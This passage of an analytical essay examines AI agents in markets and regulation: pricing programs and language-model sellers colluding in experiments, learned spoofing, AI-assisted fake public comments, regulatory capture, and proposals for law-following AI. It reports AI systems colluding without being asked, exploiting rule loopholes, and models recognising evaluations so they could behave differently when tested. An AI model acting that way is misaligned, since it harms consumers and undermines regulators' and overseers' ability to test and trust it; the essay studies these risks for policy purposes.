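In both cases the programs earned more than they would have under competition, trading became more expensive for others, and prices were less accurate. Better reasoning could make a learned threat more effective, but it should weaken collusion that results from poor learning, because a better learner would discover that large orders are profitable. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues suggested that traders might stick with basic programs, since an upgrade would start an arms race that left all of them worse off. But each trader would gain by upgrading first, so they would have to collude to keep using basic programs.

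The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their behavior stabilized. At one round a second, that would take about eight months to 1,600 years. Funds train trading programs in simulated markets, where rounds take almost no time, but a fund can't include its competitors' secret programs in the simulation.

### Critiques and field evidence

Some apparent collusion may be an artefact of how researchers set up the experiments. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin, who found that high prices can result when programs experiment too little, and that forcing the programs to experiment more brings prices down. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that other learning methods can converge to the competitive outcome when sellers choose quantities.

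Collusion also depends on when sellers update their prices. In most experiments, all sellers change prices at the same moment, which seldom happens in real markets. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) studied sellers that update at different times. Under these conditions, programs that couldn't observe rivals' prices mostly stopped producing high prices, while programs that could see a rival's current price were much more likely to keep colluding through rewards and punishments.

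Real sellers also differ from one another. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much such differences affect collusion, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They varied the agents' patience by changing the period over which each had to maximise profit, and limited some agents' access to their rivals' past prices.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
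|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |

The results mostly match the theory. Short-sighted agents competed, and five sellers found it much harder to collude than two, but prices were higher with three sellers than with two. Larger and smaller models also colluded with each other almost as well as identical models did, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. An advantage in capability may therefore help sellers coordinate.

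Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile, but customers in their study still paid 7% to 10% above the competitive price when sellers differed in patience or data. Fish and colleagues also found prices above the competitive level when two GPT-4 sellers had different instructions. The seller whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and made more money, so a firm with a more cautious rival has a reason to adopt the more aggressive wording. Neither study let firms revise their instructions in response.

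The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms around 2017. Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), which found that profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. This suggests weaker competition, because a station should have gained by adopting the software alone if it were simply better at predicting demand. The margin data don't show how the software produced this effect, though, so the result doesn't confirm that the programs had learned to threaten one another.

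### Many agents built on one model

Having many sellers protects a market from collusion only if they act separately. A hundred shops that get their prices from one AI model might behave more like one large seller than a hundred small ones. If ten sellers used two models, and each model set prices for the joint benefit of its clients, the number of independent sellers would fall from ten to two. In the simple market described above, the discount factor needed for collusion would then fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

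This argument assumes that copies of a model share a goal, but normally they don't. Each copy has instructions to make money for its own client, and undercutting another copy's client is a good way to do that. The five patient agents in the DeepSeek experiment were copies of one model, yet they raised prices by only 3%, so using the same model is not enough to make sellers act like a single seller.

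Copies of an AI model might find it easier to collude if they knew they were copies. Hadfield and Koh discuss a result by Tennenholtz (2004) about programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each petrol station uses a program that charges the high price if the rival's code is identical and the low price otherwise. Both charge the high price and earn $1,000. A station that changed its program would face a rival charging the low price, and could earn at most $600. The high price is therefore stable even if the stations compete only once, so the sellers don't need to care about future profits. Fish and colleagues didn't tell GPT-4 that it was playing against itself, so their experiment doesn't test this possibility.

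AI agents can also distort prices without any strategy, by making the same mistakes. According to Hadfield and Koh, prices can still reflect what people want when the AI agents shopping for them make mistakes, as long as markets are large and the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. Suppose each of 10,000 agents misjudges a product's value to the person it shops for by about $10. If the errors are independent, the average is off by about 10 cents. If a quarter of the variance comes from a flaw that all the agents share, the average is off by about $5, and adding more agents doesn't help.

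Separate firms can also become linked through a common supplier. Dou and colleagues compare traders who rely on similar foundation models to a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a company that serves them all. In their simulations every trader used the same algorithm with the same settings, and they say this helped both kinds of collusion but wasn't strictly necessary.

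### Agreement and intent in the law

American cartel law prohibits agreements between competitors. If two petrol stations watch each other's signs and each decides not to cut prices, they have not made an agreement, even if motorists pay more as a result. This rule made sense when people needed to talk to collude reliably. It works badly if software can reach the same result by watching prices.

Recent cases have mostly involved firms that use the same pricing service. RealPage, for example, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Under a court judgment it accepted in November 2025, RealPage may use only rental data at least 12 months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a monitor. The judgment leaves pricing software legal but restricts the exchange of confidential information through it.

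The outcome of private lawsuits has depended on whether the competitors agreed with one another or only bought the same product. In December 2024 a court in Seattle let a price-fixing claim against Yardi, another supplier of rental software, go ahead. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotels, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* and *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves.

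In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, considered two competitors that give confidential data to the same language model and follow its price recommendations. He said investigators may find an agreement if each competitor knows that its data will shape the advice the other receives. On whose intent counts, he said that "intent travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system".

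That approach could cover a firm that knowingly uses an AI agent to fix prices. It is less helpful in the GPT-4 experiment, where the sellers shared no confidential data and saw only each other's prices. Both owners could have acted in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it wouldn't. In the vending-machine simulation, the model did make something like an agreement, but without being asked to.

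Criminal liability is even less certain. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* notes that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. A 2015 prosecution ended in a guilty plea, and the Justice Department considered criminal charges over rental software before choosing a civil case.

Market-manipulation law has a similar problem with intent. Traders cancel honest orders all the time, so an order counts as spoofing only if the trader never meant it to be filled. A trading program trained only to make money may learn that placing and cancelling certain orders is profitable. Its owner never chose to deceive anyone, and it is unclear whether the program intended anything in the legal sense. An owner who sees what the program is doing and leaves it running is easier to blame. A broad ban on manipulation, like the one FERC used against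 JPMorgan, may also help when no specific rule fits the conduct.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling learned behaviour collusion. He argues that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues describe programs with no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word, but a customer pays the same inflated price whether the sellers conspired or their software learned to avoid price cuts. Keppo and colleagues argue that policy should focus on this harm.

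A law against high prices would require courts to work out what the competitive price should have been, and an honest firm could break it by declining to start a price war. Investigators could instead copy a firm's pricing software, show it a rival's price cut and see whether it retaliates, much as Fish and colleagues rewound and altered their simulations. A firm that matches a competitor's lower price might look similar, so the test would have to distinguish ordinary competition from punishment. The test would also miss artificial stupidity, which involves no threat of retaliation.

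Automation may make deliberate cartels easier to catch. Glad points out that automated bids and requests to a language model leave records, and that engineers and salespeople may now know about arrangements that executives once kept to themselves. In January 2026 his division paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, in a case about rigged online car auctions.

### Changing how markets work

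Some problems are easier to fix through market design than through punishment. Traders spend heavily on speed, for example, because most exchanges process orders one at a time. Suppose news raises a share's value from $100 to $101 while somebody's old offer to sell at $100 is still on the exchange. The first buyer to reach it makes $1, and a buyer who arrives a millionth of a second later gets nothing.

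Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and fills them at a single price. Several fast traders can then reach the old offer in time, so they have to outbid one another until the price is close to $101. This makes a tiny speed advantage worth almost nothing, but better information is still valuable.

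Batch auctions wouldn't stop traders from colluding. The simulated market in which Dou and colleagues found collusion already filled all the orders in each round at one price. A market redesign has to address the particular weakness that participants exploit.

Spoofing exploits the strong influence of visible orders on prices. An exchange could hide part of the order book, or limit how far displayed orders can move the price, as *TradeGauntlet* does with its caps, but honest traders would then learn less from one another's orders.

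Tacit collusion depends on rivals noticing a price cut quickly, so regulators could limit the data that pricing software can use. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* recommends this because pricing programs colluded far less reliably when given only a rival's average price since their last update. But shoppers also need current prices, and a website that helps motorists find cheap petrol also shows each station what its rivals charge. Restrictions on confidential data, like those imposed on RealPage, avoid this conflict but leave public prices available to the software.

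An online marketplace can also give more prominence to sellers who cut their prices. If the extra customers raised the one-day profit from undercutting from $1,500 to $2,500 in the petrol-station example, the discount factor needed for collusion would rise from 0.56 to 0.79. That alone wouldn't stop very patient sellers who respond within a day, but it would help where rivals react slowly. Researchers developed this idea for Q-learning programs, and Keppo and colleagues warn that language models raise different problems.

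AI shopping agents could put similar pressure on sellers by checking every shop and switching to the cheapest. Hadfield and Koh expect easier search to strengthen competition, but that depends on sellers not being able to steer the agents easily. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which a platform and its sellers independently learned to exploit shopping agents' biases. This harmed consumers even though there was no agreement to collude.

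## Regulators: information, capture and public comments

Regulators set limits for firms that know more about their own costs and risks than the regulators do. A carmaker knows what its engines emit on the road, and a bank knows which of its loans are in trouble. The regulator can ask the firm, but in the earlier example of a firm whose costs are either $10 or $20 a unit, it could get a truthful answer only by letting the firm keep some of the profit it would have made by lying. Economists call the profit it keeps an *information rent*. A regulator can also send inspectors, but then the firm has a reason to win them over.

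### How an industry captures its regulator

*Regulatory capture* is the steering of a regulator towards the interests of those it regulates and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation and get it designed for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. He found that in the early 1930s American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where road competition threatened railways less.

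Stigler explained capture by arguing that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule adds $2 a year to the bills of 10 million customers, and the $20 million is split equally among four firms. Each firm gains $5 million a year, which is enough to pay for many lobbyists. A customer who spent an hour reading about the rule would lose time worth more than the $2 it costs her each year.

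A chatbot could read a proposed rule for a consumer and draft an objection in seconds. But one more objection has almost no chance of changing the result, so the consumer still has little reason to send it. The chatbot would be more useful to a consumer group that already speaks for thousands of people.

Stigler said little about what happens inside an agency. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole filled this gap in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), with a model in which Congress relies on an agency to investigate a firm:

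1. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress doesn't.
2. The agency investigates. Sometimes it finds proof that costs are low, and sometimes it finds nothing. It can hide proof but can't forge it.
3. The firm can offer the agency's officials something in return for hiding the proof.
4. The agency either shows Congress the proof or says that it found nothing.
5. Congress sets the firm's contract. If it has seen proof, it pays only the low cost. If not, it has to leave a low-cost firm its information rent.

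Suppose Congress buys 100 units at $20 when it has no proof, and the firm's true cost is $10. The proof would cost the firm $1,000, so the firm would spend up to $1,000 to keep it hidden. But bribery is a crime, and legal favours such as a well-paid job after leaving the agency cost the firm more than they are worth to the official. If the firm has to spend $4 to give officials a benefit worth $1 to them, the most it can offer is worth $250. The agency will therefore report honestly if

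*s* ≥ *R* / (1 + *λ*),

where *s* is the agency's reward for producing the proof, *R* is the firm's information rent and 1 + *λ* is what the firm spends to pass on a benefit worth $1. Here *R* is $1,000 and *λ* is 3, so the reward has to be at least $250.

Congress can provide the reward, perhaps as promotions or a larger budget. It can raise *λ*, for example by banning officials from working for firms they used to regulate. It can also lower *R* by ordering less when it has no proof. Cutting the order to 40 units, as in the earlier example, would reduce the necessary reward to $100. In Laffont and Tirole's version, firms can also cut their costs through effort. Congress lowers the stakes by reimbursing more of a firm's actual costs, which gives the firm less reason to economise.

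The model also predicts that interest groups that benefit from Congress's ignorance will have more influence over an agency than groups that want the facts to come out, because the agency can withhold evidence but cannot invent it.

### Which terms AI changes

AI could help an agency find proof more often. Software can read every report a firm files and flag inconsistent figures, while human inspectors can check only a few reports. Firms can use the same tools to hide important information while handing over accurate records, as JPMorgan's staff did without AI when they sent the grid operator accounting reports that the bidding team didn't use.

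AI also makes favours cheaper to provide when they consist of intellectual work, such as an economic analysis or a draft rule that an understaffed agency may welcome. It doesn't make a job or a campaign donation any cheaper. If the cost of giving officials a benefit worth $1 fell from $4 to $2, the reward needed to keep the agency honest would double to $500.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency knows the truth and the firm pays it to stay silent. The model leaves out deception, but a firm could get the same result by misleading an honest agency or overwhelming it with documents. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called overwhelming an agency in this way *information capture*. AI has probably reduced the cost of misleading or overwhelming an agency much more than the cost of buying its silence.

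Capture by AI participants would mean that AI systems were steering a regulator, in any industry, for a client or for their own ends. AI companies' lobbying over the rules for AI is a separate subject. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy specialists about how these companies influence regulation, and the specialists most often mentioned agenda-setting and direct advocacy. This is capture of the kind Stigler described, and it would work in much the same way in other industries.

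There is hardly any direct evidence of AI systems capturing agencies, and no well-documented case. The evidence comes from persuasion experiments, simulations, and comment campaigns in which AI's role is disputed.

### Fake comments before chatbots

Before making a rule, a US federal agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider them, as *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) explains. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted the comments published on the government's main website for this purpose. The average rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015, long before chatbots, and then to 1.52 million in 2016–2025. A small number of proposals that attracted organised campaigns drove the growth.

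The largest known comment fraud also came before them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, according to Tali Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021), an Associated Press report.

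| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position on net neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Companies paid by a broadband industry group | More than 8.5 million | Against |
| A 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | For |
| Unknown | More than 1.6 million | For |

The industry group spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. It hired marketing companies to recruit supporters, but they instead copied names and addresses they already had, and one used data from a breach. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband firms knew about the fraud.

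Language models have made it easier to write comments that all look different, but have done little to make sending them in bulk easier, because a teenager could already send millions. Farrell and Schneier pointed out in *'Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that investigators caught the FCC campaign because it was crude, and they expected AI to produce comments that seemed genuine. A small experiment in 2019 had already supported this expectation. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all those received. People he surveyed did no better than chance at telling which comments were real.

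### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted 7–5 against rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The board normally gets a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. They came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

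Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that one email thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule his staff had written, and that several emails under different names came from the same address. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied; two confirmed that they had written the emails, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

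Nobody has established that AI wrote the comments. CiviClick's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that it didn't, though he said other clients use the company's AI tools to write messages. He also suggested that the three people might have forgotten. An environmental group that supported the rules doubts his denial and wants an investigation.

The effect on the vote is also uncertain. The consultant who ran the campaign claimed that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he had a reason to advertise his success. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* mentions other pressures on the board, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue and residents' worries about the cost of new appliances. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules. The margin was two votes, so the emails or any of these other pressures could have decided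 the outcome.

Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, another firm that advertises its AI tools ran an email campaign against air-quality rules, and ten people denied sending the emails that carried their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the people named on them hadn't sent any. As in 2017, these cases involve using people's names without permission, which is fraud whether or not AI wrote the emails.

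AI can also overwhelm an agency without any fraud. An adviser at the US Department of Transportation said that requests to industry for information or proposals used to bring in about 10 responses and now bring in 500, "because everybody puts it in a chatbot" (FedScoop, *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*). If each response takes two hours to evaluate, the work grows from 20 hours to 1,000, or about half a year for one employee. As in the courts, people who save time by using AI can create more work for those who have to read what they submit.

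### Weighing reasons and checking identities

The law already gives federal agencies a partial defence against mass comments, because it requires them to respond to the substance of comments but not to consider how many they receive. A million copies of one argument count legally as one argument. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. This could mean that agencies resist pressure, or that they cite comments mainly to protect themselves in court.

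Comment counts were unreliable even without AI. Until September 2026, Regulations.gov asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities their comment represented, and added any number up to 999,999 to the total it displayed. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on a land-management proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. A maintenance order for a single model of Airbus aircraft still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. News reports cited the inflated total for a rule on federal grants as a measure of public interest.

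Weighing reasons also has drawbacks, because somebody has to read the comments and the method favours groups that can afford lawyers and data. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) describes research by Libgober and Rashin, who found that most comments on important financial rules simply provided information and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. AI could help a small business explain how a rule would affect it, but it could also help a large firm produce hundreds of plausible technical objections. A court may strike down a rule if the agency failed to answer an important objection. If each objection took a specialist 20 hours, 500 would take one person about five years.

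Elected boards often want to know how many residents object, and they can't learn that from a good argument. They could survey residents chosen at random. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and a campaign can't flood it because the regulator picks who takes part. But surveys cost money, many people don't answer, and those who do may know little about furnaces.

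Identity checks directly address the use of stolen names. The Los Angeles regulator is considering a secure portal and a way to verify that each sender is human. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* quotes planners who warn that intrusive checks put people off and risk data leaks. They suggest asking for less, such as a postcode, though a campaign that buys mailing lists will have postcodes too. Stricter checks could also silence an employee who would report a safety problem only anonymously. No identity check would stop a real person from signing a letter written by a lobbyist's software.

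A bill introduced in California in February 2026 would let public agencies ignore feedback generated by AI. An agency would first need to recognise it, and software that detects AI text makes mistakes. A resident who used a chatbot because she writes poorly in English could have her comment ignored. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted comments, cites the federal Comment Integrity and Management Act, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2024 but which never became law. In October 2026 the body that advises federal agencies on procedure began a study of how they process comments, according to the National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*.

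### Drafting clauses and persuading officials

Comment campaigns are public, so opponents can see them. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe a less visible method in their essay *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023). Lobbyists often seek small clauses that benefit a narrow interest, which the political scientist Amy McKay calls *microlegislation*. For example, a pollution law might exempt "facilities of between 40 and 45 megawatts that opened before 2004", a technical-sounding clause that might describe exactly one power plant.

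Schneier and Sanders suggested that AI could propose many such clauses, estimate what each would be worth to a client and work out which legislators to approach. This is the loophole search described earlier, except that the lobbyist creates the loophole. Reviewers might not notice it, just as models missed most of the planted flaws in the Legal Zero-Days test.

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) was an early test of part of this process. A model read summaries of bills before Congress and judged whether each was relevant to a particular company. When it judged a bill relevant, it drafted a letter asking the sponsor for changes. The model was only slightly more accurate than always answering "irrelevant", and its predecessor was less accurate than that baseline. Nay didn't send the letters, and far stronger models have since appeared, so the result is a poor guide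 to what a lobbyist could do with current models.

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 7,000 state legislators letters on several political issues, some written by students and others by GPT-3. The reply rate was only about two percentage points lower for the GPT-3 letters. A reply shows that a letter passed as a constituent's, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Officials may be harder to persuade than donors because they hear from the other side, have staff who can check claims, and may have to defend their decisions in court. Human lobbyists also offer access, campaign help and future jobs, which a chatbot can't.

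If software drafts an official's rules, a lobbyist may not need to persuade the official. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) discusses a US Department of Transportation plan to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer reportedly said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. Agencies don't acknowledge using AI for particular rules, according to the abstract of a paper by Bridget Dooling, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

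If an agency used a publicly available model to summarise comments and draft the rule, a firm could buy access to the same model and rewrite its comment until the model's draft contained the clause it wanted. A litigant could rehearse in the same way with a model used by a court. No firm is known to have done this, and the agency's private instructions to the model would make rehearsal less reliable. But if agencies keep their use of AI secret, outsiders will have trouble finding out whether anyone has tried.

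### Passing the test without meeting the standard

Regulators also test products and inspect firms, which should make them less dependent on what they are told, but software can defeat a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to recognise an official emissions test, and switched on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The scheme was exposed after researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on ordinary roads, and the US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in September 2015.

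Volkswagen's engineers had to deliberately write the software that cheated emissions tests. A system trained to score well on a predictable test might learn to behave differently during it without anyone asking it to. If the product being tested is itself an AI model, it may also recognise the test. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish evaluations from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. A model needs this ability to cheat on a test, but may have it without cheating.

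Qiu and Shan (2026), in *Testing under Strategic Manipulation*, ask more generally which test procedures work when candidates can temporarily alter what the tests measure. They start with European banks, which must hold enough capital relative to their total assets, which they report quarterly, and enough liquid assets, such as cash, which they report monthly. Some banks legally reduced their liquid assets just before the end of a quarter, which made the capital ratio look better, and then built them up again.

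Suppose a bank has $2.9 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets. Its ratio of capital to assets is 2.9%, below the 3% minimum. If it uses $5 billion of cash to repay debts, its assets fall to $95 billion and the ratio rises to 3.05%. After the test, it borrows the $5 billion back. If the two tests fall on different days, the bank can pass both without ever meeting both requirements at once.

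In Qiu and Shan's model, a candidate changes its measured attributes before each test. Larger changes cost more, and the candidate will spend no more than passing is worth. The regulator wants to pass as many qualified candidates as it can without passing any unqualified ones.

When there is only one requirement, the regulator can keep unqualified firms from faking their way through by raising the bar. Suppose a firm needs a true score of 50 to qualify, and passing is worth enough that firms will fake up to 10 points. If the regulator sets the bar at 60, a firm with a true score of 49 can't profitably reach it, while a firm with a score of 50 just can. The drawback is that qualified firms with true scores between 50 and 60 now have to fake points to pass.

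With two requirements, the order of the tests matters. Qiu and Shan prove that the regulator does best by announcing a fixed order and making the tests stricter than the real requirements. Under the same tests, a random order makes cheating harder, because candidates can't prepare for one test at a time, but it also makes passing harder for qualified candidates.

The regulator can do better still by talking to candidates first and offering them a choice of two procedures, each with its own tests in a fixed order. Both procedures keep out every unqualified candidate, so the regulator can let candidates choose freely, and every qualified candidate can pass at least one. Qiu and Shan suggest that a chatbot could sort the candidates cheaply. But competitors would then face different tests, and a regulator might struggle to convince them that this was fair.

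These results assume that the regulator knows how much faking costs. If AI halved the cost in the one-requirement example, firms could fake up to 20 points, and a firm with a true score of 40 would clear the bar of 60. The regulator would have to notice and raise the bar to 70, and honest firms would have to fake even more. At some point it becomes cheaper to measure the true score, as researchers did when they tested Volkswagen's cars on ordinary roads. The model doesn't include this option.

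### The Poisoned Apple effect

A firm may be able to influence a regulator without giving it false information. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes how a party could release a technology it will never use so that the regulator changes the rules in that party's favour.

In the main example, Alice and Bob have to divide a sum of money that shrinks the longer they argue. Each picks one of the available AI models to bargain for them. Before they choose, a regulator sets the rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages and whether there is a deadline. The regulator wants the most equal split and measures fairness as 1 − 4(*p* − 0.5)², where *p* is Alice's share. An even split scores 1 and a 60–40 split scores 0.96.

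At first there are four models, A to D. The regulator works out which models Alice and Bob would choose under each set of rules, and picks Market 4, whose rules give the fairest result. Alice gets 0.49 of the original sum, Bob gets 0.50, and fairness is 1.00 after rounding.

Alice then releases a fifth model, E, which anyone may use. If the regulator kept the rules of Market 4, Alice would bargain with E and fairness would fall to 0.976. Market 8 is now the fairest option, with a score of 0.990, so the regulator switches to it. In Market 8 neither player wants to use E, and Alice gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

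| | Alice | Bob | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market 4, before the release of E | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Market 8, after the release of E | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Alice has gained 0.03 and Bob has lost 0.04 because of a model that nobody uses. The regulator acted correctly at every step, given its goal. It was reacting to what Alice would have done with E under the old rules.

Shapira and colleagues estimated the payoffs from games between 13 language models. They tested every way of adding one of these models to a smaller set of the others, which gave more than 50,000 additions for each type of game and each goal the regulator might have. Some additions helped one player and hurt the other, and in about a third of those cases neither player used the new model afterwards. New models did less harm when the regulator wanted to maximise the players' total gains than when it wanted equality.

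The calculations show that the effect is possible, but nobody has documented it in a real market. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The regulator in the study knows exactly how every model would perform under every set of rules, and rewrites the rules to gain 0.014 on its fairness scale. Real agencies have much less precise information and take months or years to change a rule. The count also includes every possible addition, whether or not a company would have had the means or motive to release that model.

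Refusing to change the rules isn't a reliable defence. When the regulator in the study kept its old rules after a release, the outcome got worse by its own measure in roughly 40% of cases. In a later version of the paper, the regulator can ban some models, but bans can amplify the effect. A regulator could wait to see whether Alice uses E before it reacts, but in the example she would use it, and the result would be about as unequal as a 58–42 split until the rules changed.

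## Designing AI agents that respect the purpose of rules

Higher filing fees, redesigned auctions and stricter tests all change the institution. Another approach is to change the participants by building AI agents that decline to exploit a rule even when its wording allows it. The most developed legal proposal of this kind sets a lower standard, requiring agents only to obey the law.

### Law-following AI

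*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the relationship between an agent and its *principal*, the person or firm it acts for. A loyal agent follows its principal's instructions and works for their benefit. If it also breaks the law whenever that serves the principal, the paper calls it an "AI henchman".

An AI henchman avoids crimes that would probably get its principal caught, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it obeys the law only when doing so benefits its principal. It may also be a better accomplice than a person, because it has no reason to testify in return for a lighter sentence, and its owner may be able to erase its memory.

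A law-following agent is loyal to its principal but refuses to act illegally for them. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongly cause. They don't ask the agent to obey every law. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power. In one of their examples, an AI prison warden uses a forged note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner could have sued a human warden, but American civil rights law gives him no claim against software, and the state may be immune.

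The agent may take some legal risk, because even careful people can't always tell what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how it should judge that risk. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but it would have to ignore ways of winning that don't make the conduct legal, such as bribing a judge or hiding evidence. Some rules that bind the government also rarely reach a court, so the agent would have little basis for predicting how a court would apply them.

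Under the proposal, an AI agent would become a "legal actor", with duties but no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could sense an imminent murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to. People who develop, possess, deploy or use agents could also have their own duty to ensure the agents follow the law.

### Lawful loopholes

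Suppose an agent is trying to win a government subsidy and has three plans. Forging records would bring in $1 million, using a loophole $800,000, and doing the work the subsidy was meant to encourage $500,000. A henchman forges the records if it expects to get away with it. A law-following agent rejects forgery and uses the loophole. Only an agent that respects the subsidy's purpose does the work and accepts $500,000.

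O'Keefe and colleagues list designing AI agents that respect the purpose of rules among their unsolved problems. They expect law-following agents to have strong incentives to find and exploit gaps in the law before lawmakers can close them.

Existing law covers part of the problem. An agent that predicted court decisions would refuse a scheme like Evelyn Gregory's tax-free reorganisation, because a court would look past its form. It would refuse even if the chance of an audit were only 5%, because it would act on how a court would rule if it heard the case. It might also have refused JPMorgan's bids because of FERC's broad ban on manipulation. But it could still help a school earn its bonus by persuading weak pupils to leave early, if no law forbade that.

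In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that training an agent to follow either the letter or the spirit of the law leaves a problem unsolved. An agent trained to follow the letter may pursue the nearest strategy the wording allows. An agent trained to follow the spirit has to judge what each law is for, and the task "collapses back into value alignment", the problem of making AI act on moral values. O'Keefe and colleagues had preferred law to values because laws come from a public process and courts can settle disputes about their meaning.

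Reading for purpose is less open-ended than this objection implies, though the objection has force. The text, earlier cases and the history of the statute constrain judges who read this way. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat the method of interpretation as a design choice. A textualist agent would keep to the meaning of the words, while a purposivist one would consider what the rule was meant to achieve. They doubt that current systems can reason well enough to interpret rules by purpose, although Claude Opus 4.5 did respect the purpose of an airline's policy once the policy included an explanation of it.

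### Whose purpose, and how far it should bind

Sometimes the purpose of a rule is obvious. California's make-whole payments, for example, were clearly not meant to reward inflated bids. Other laws have several purposes. Congress meant the Hatch–Waxman Act both to bring cheap generic drugs to market and to preserve the rewards for inventing new ones, so a brand-name company and its generic rival can each claim to be defending the Act's purpose. Some gaps are deliberate exceptions that legislators accepted to win enough votes, and an agent that refused to use them would be undoing that bargain.

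Somebody also has to decide when a use of a rule's text defeats its purpose. If the principal decides, the restraint will tend to disappear whenever it costs money. If the developer decides, its reading will govern all its customers. Courts have the authority but can take years. Relying on them also concentrates power, because a single judge's ruling could change the conduct of every law-following agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

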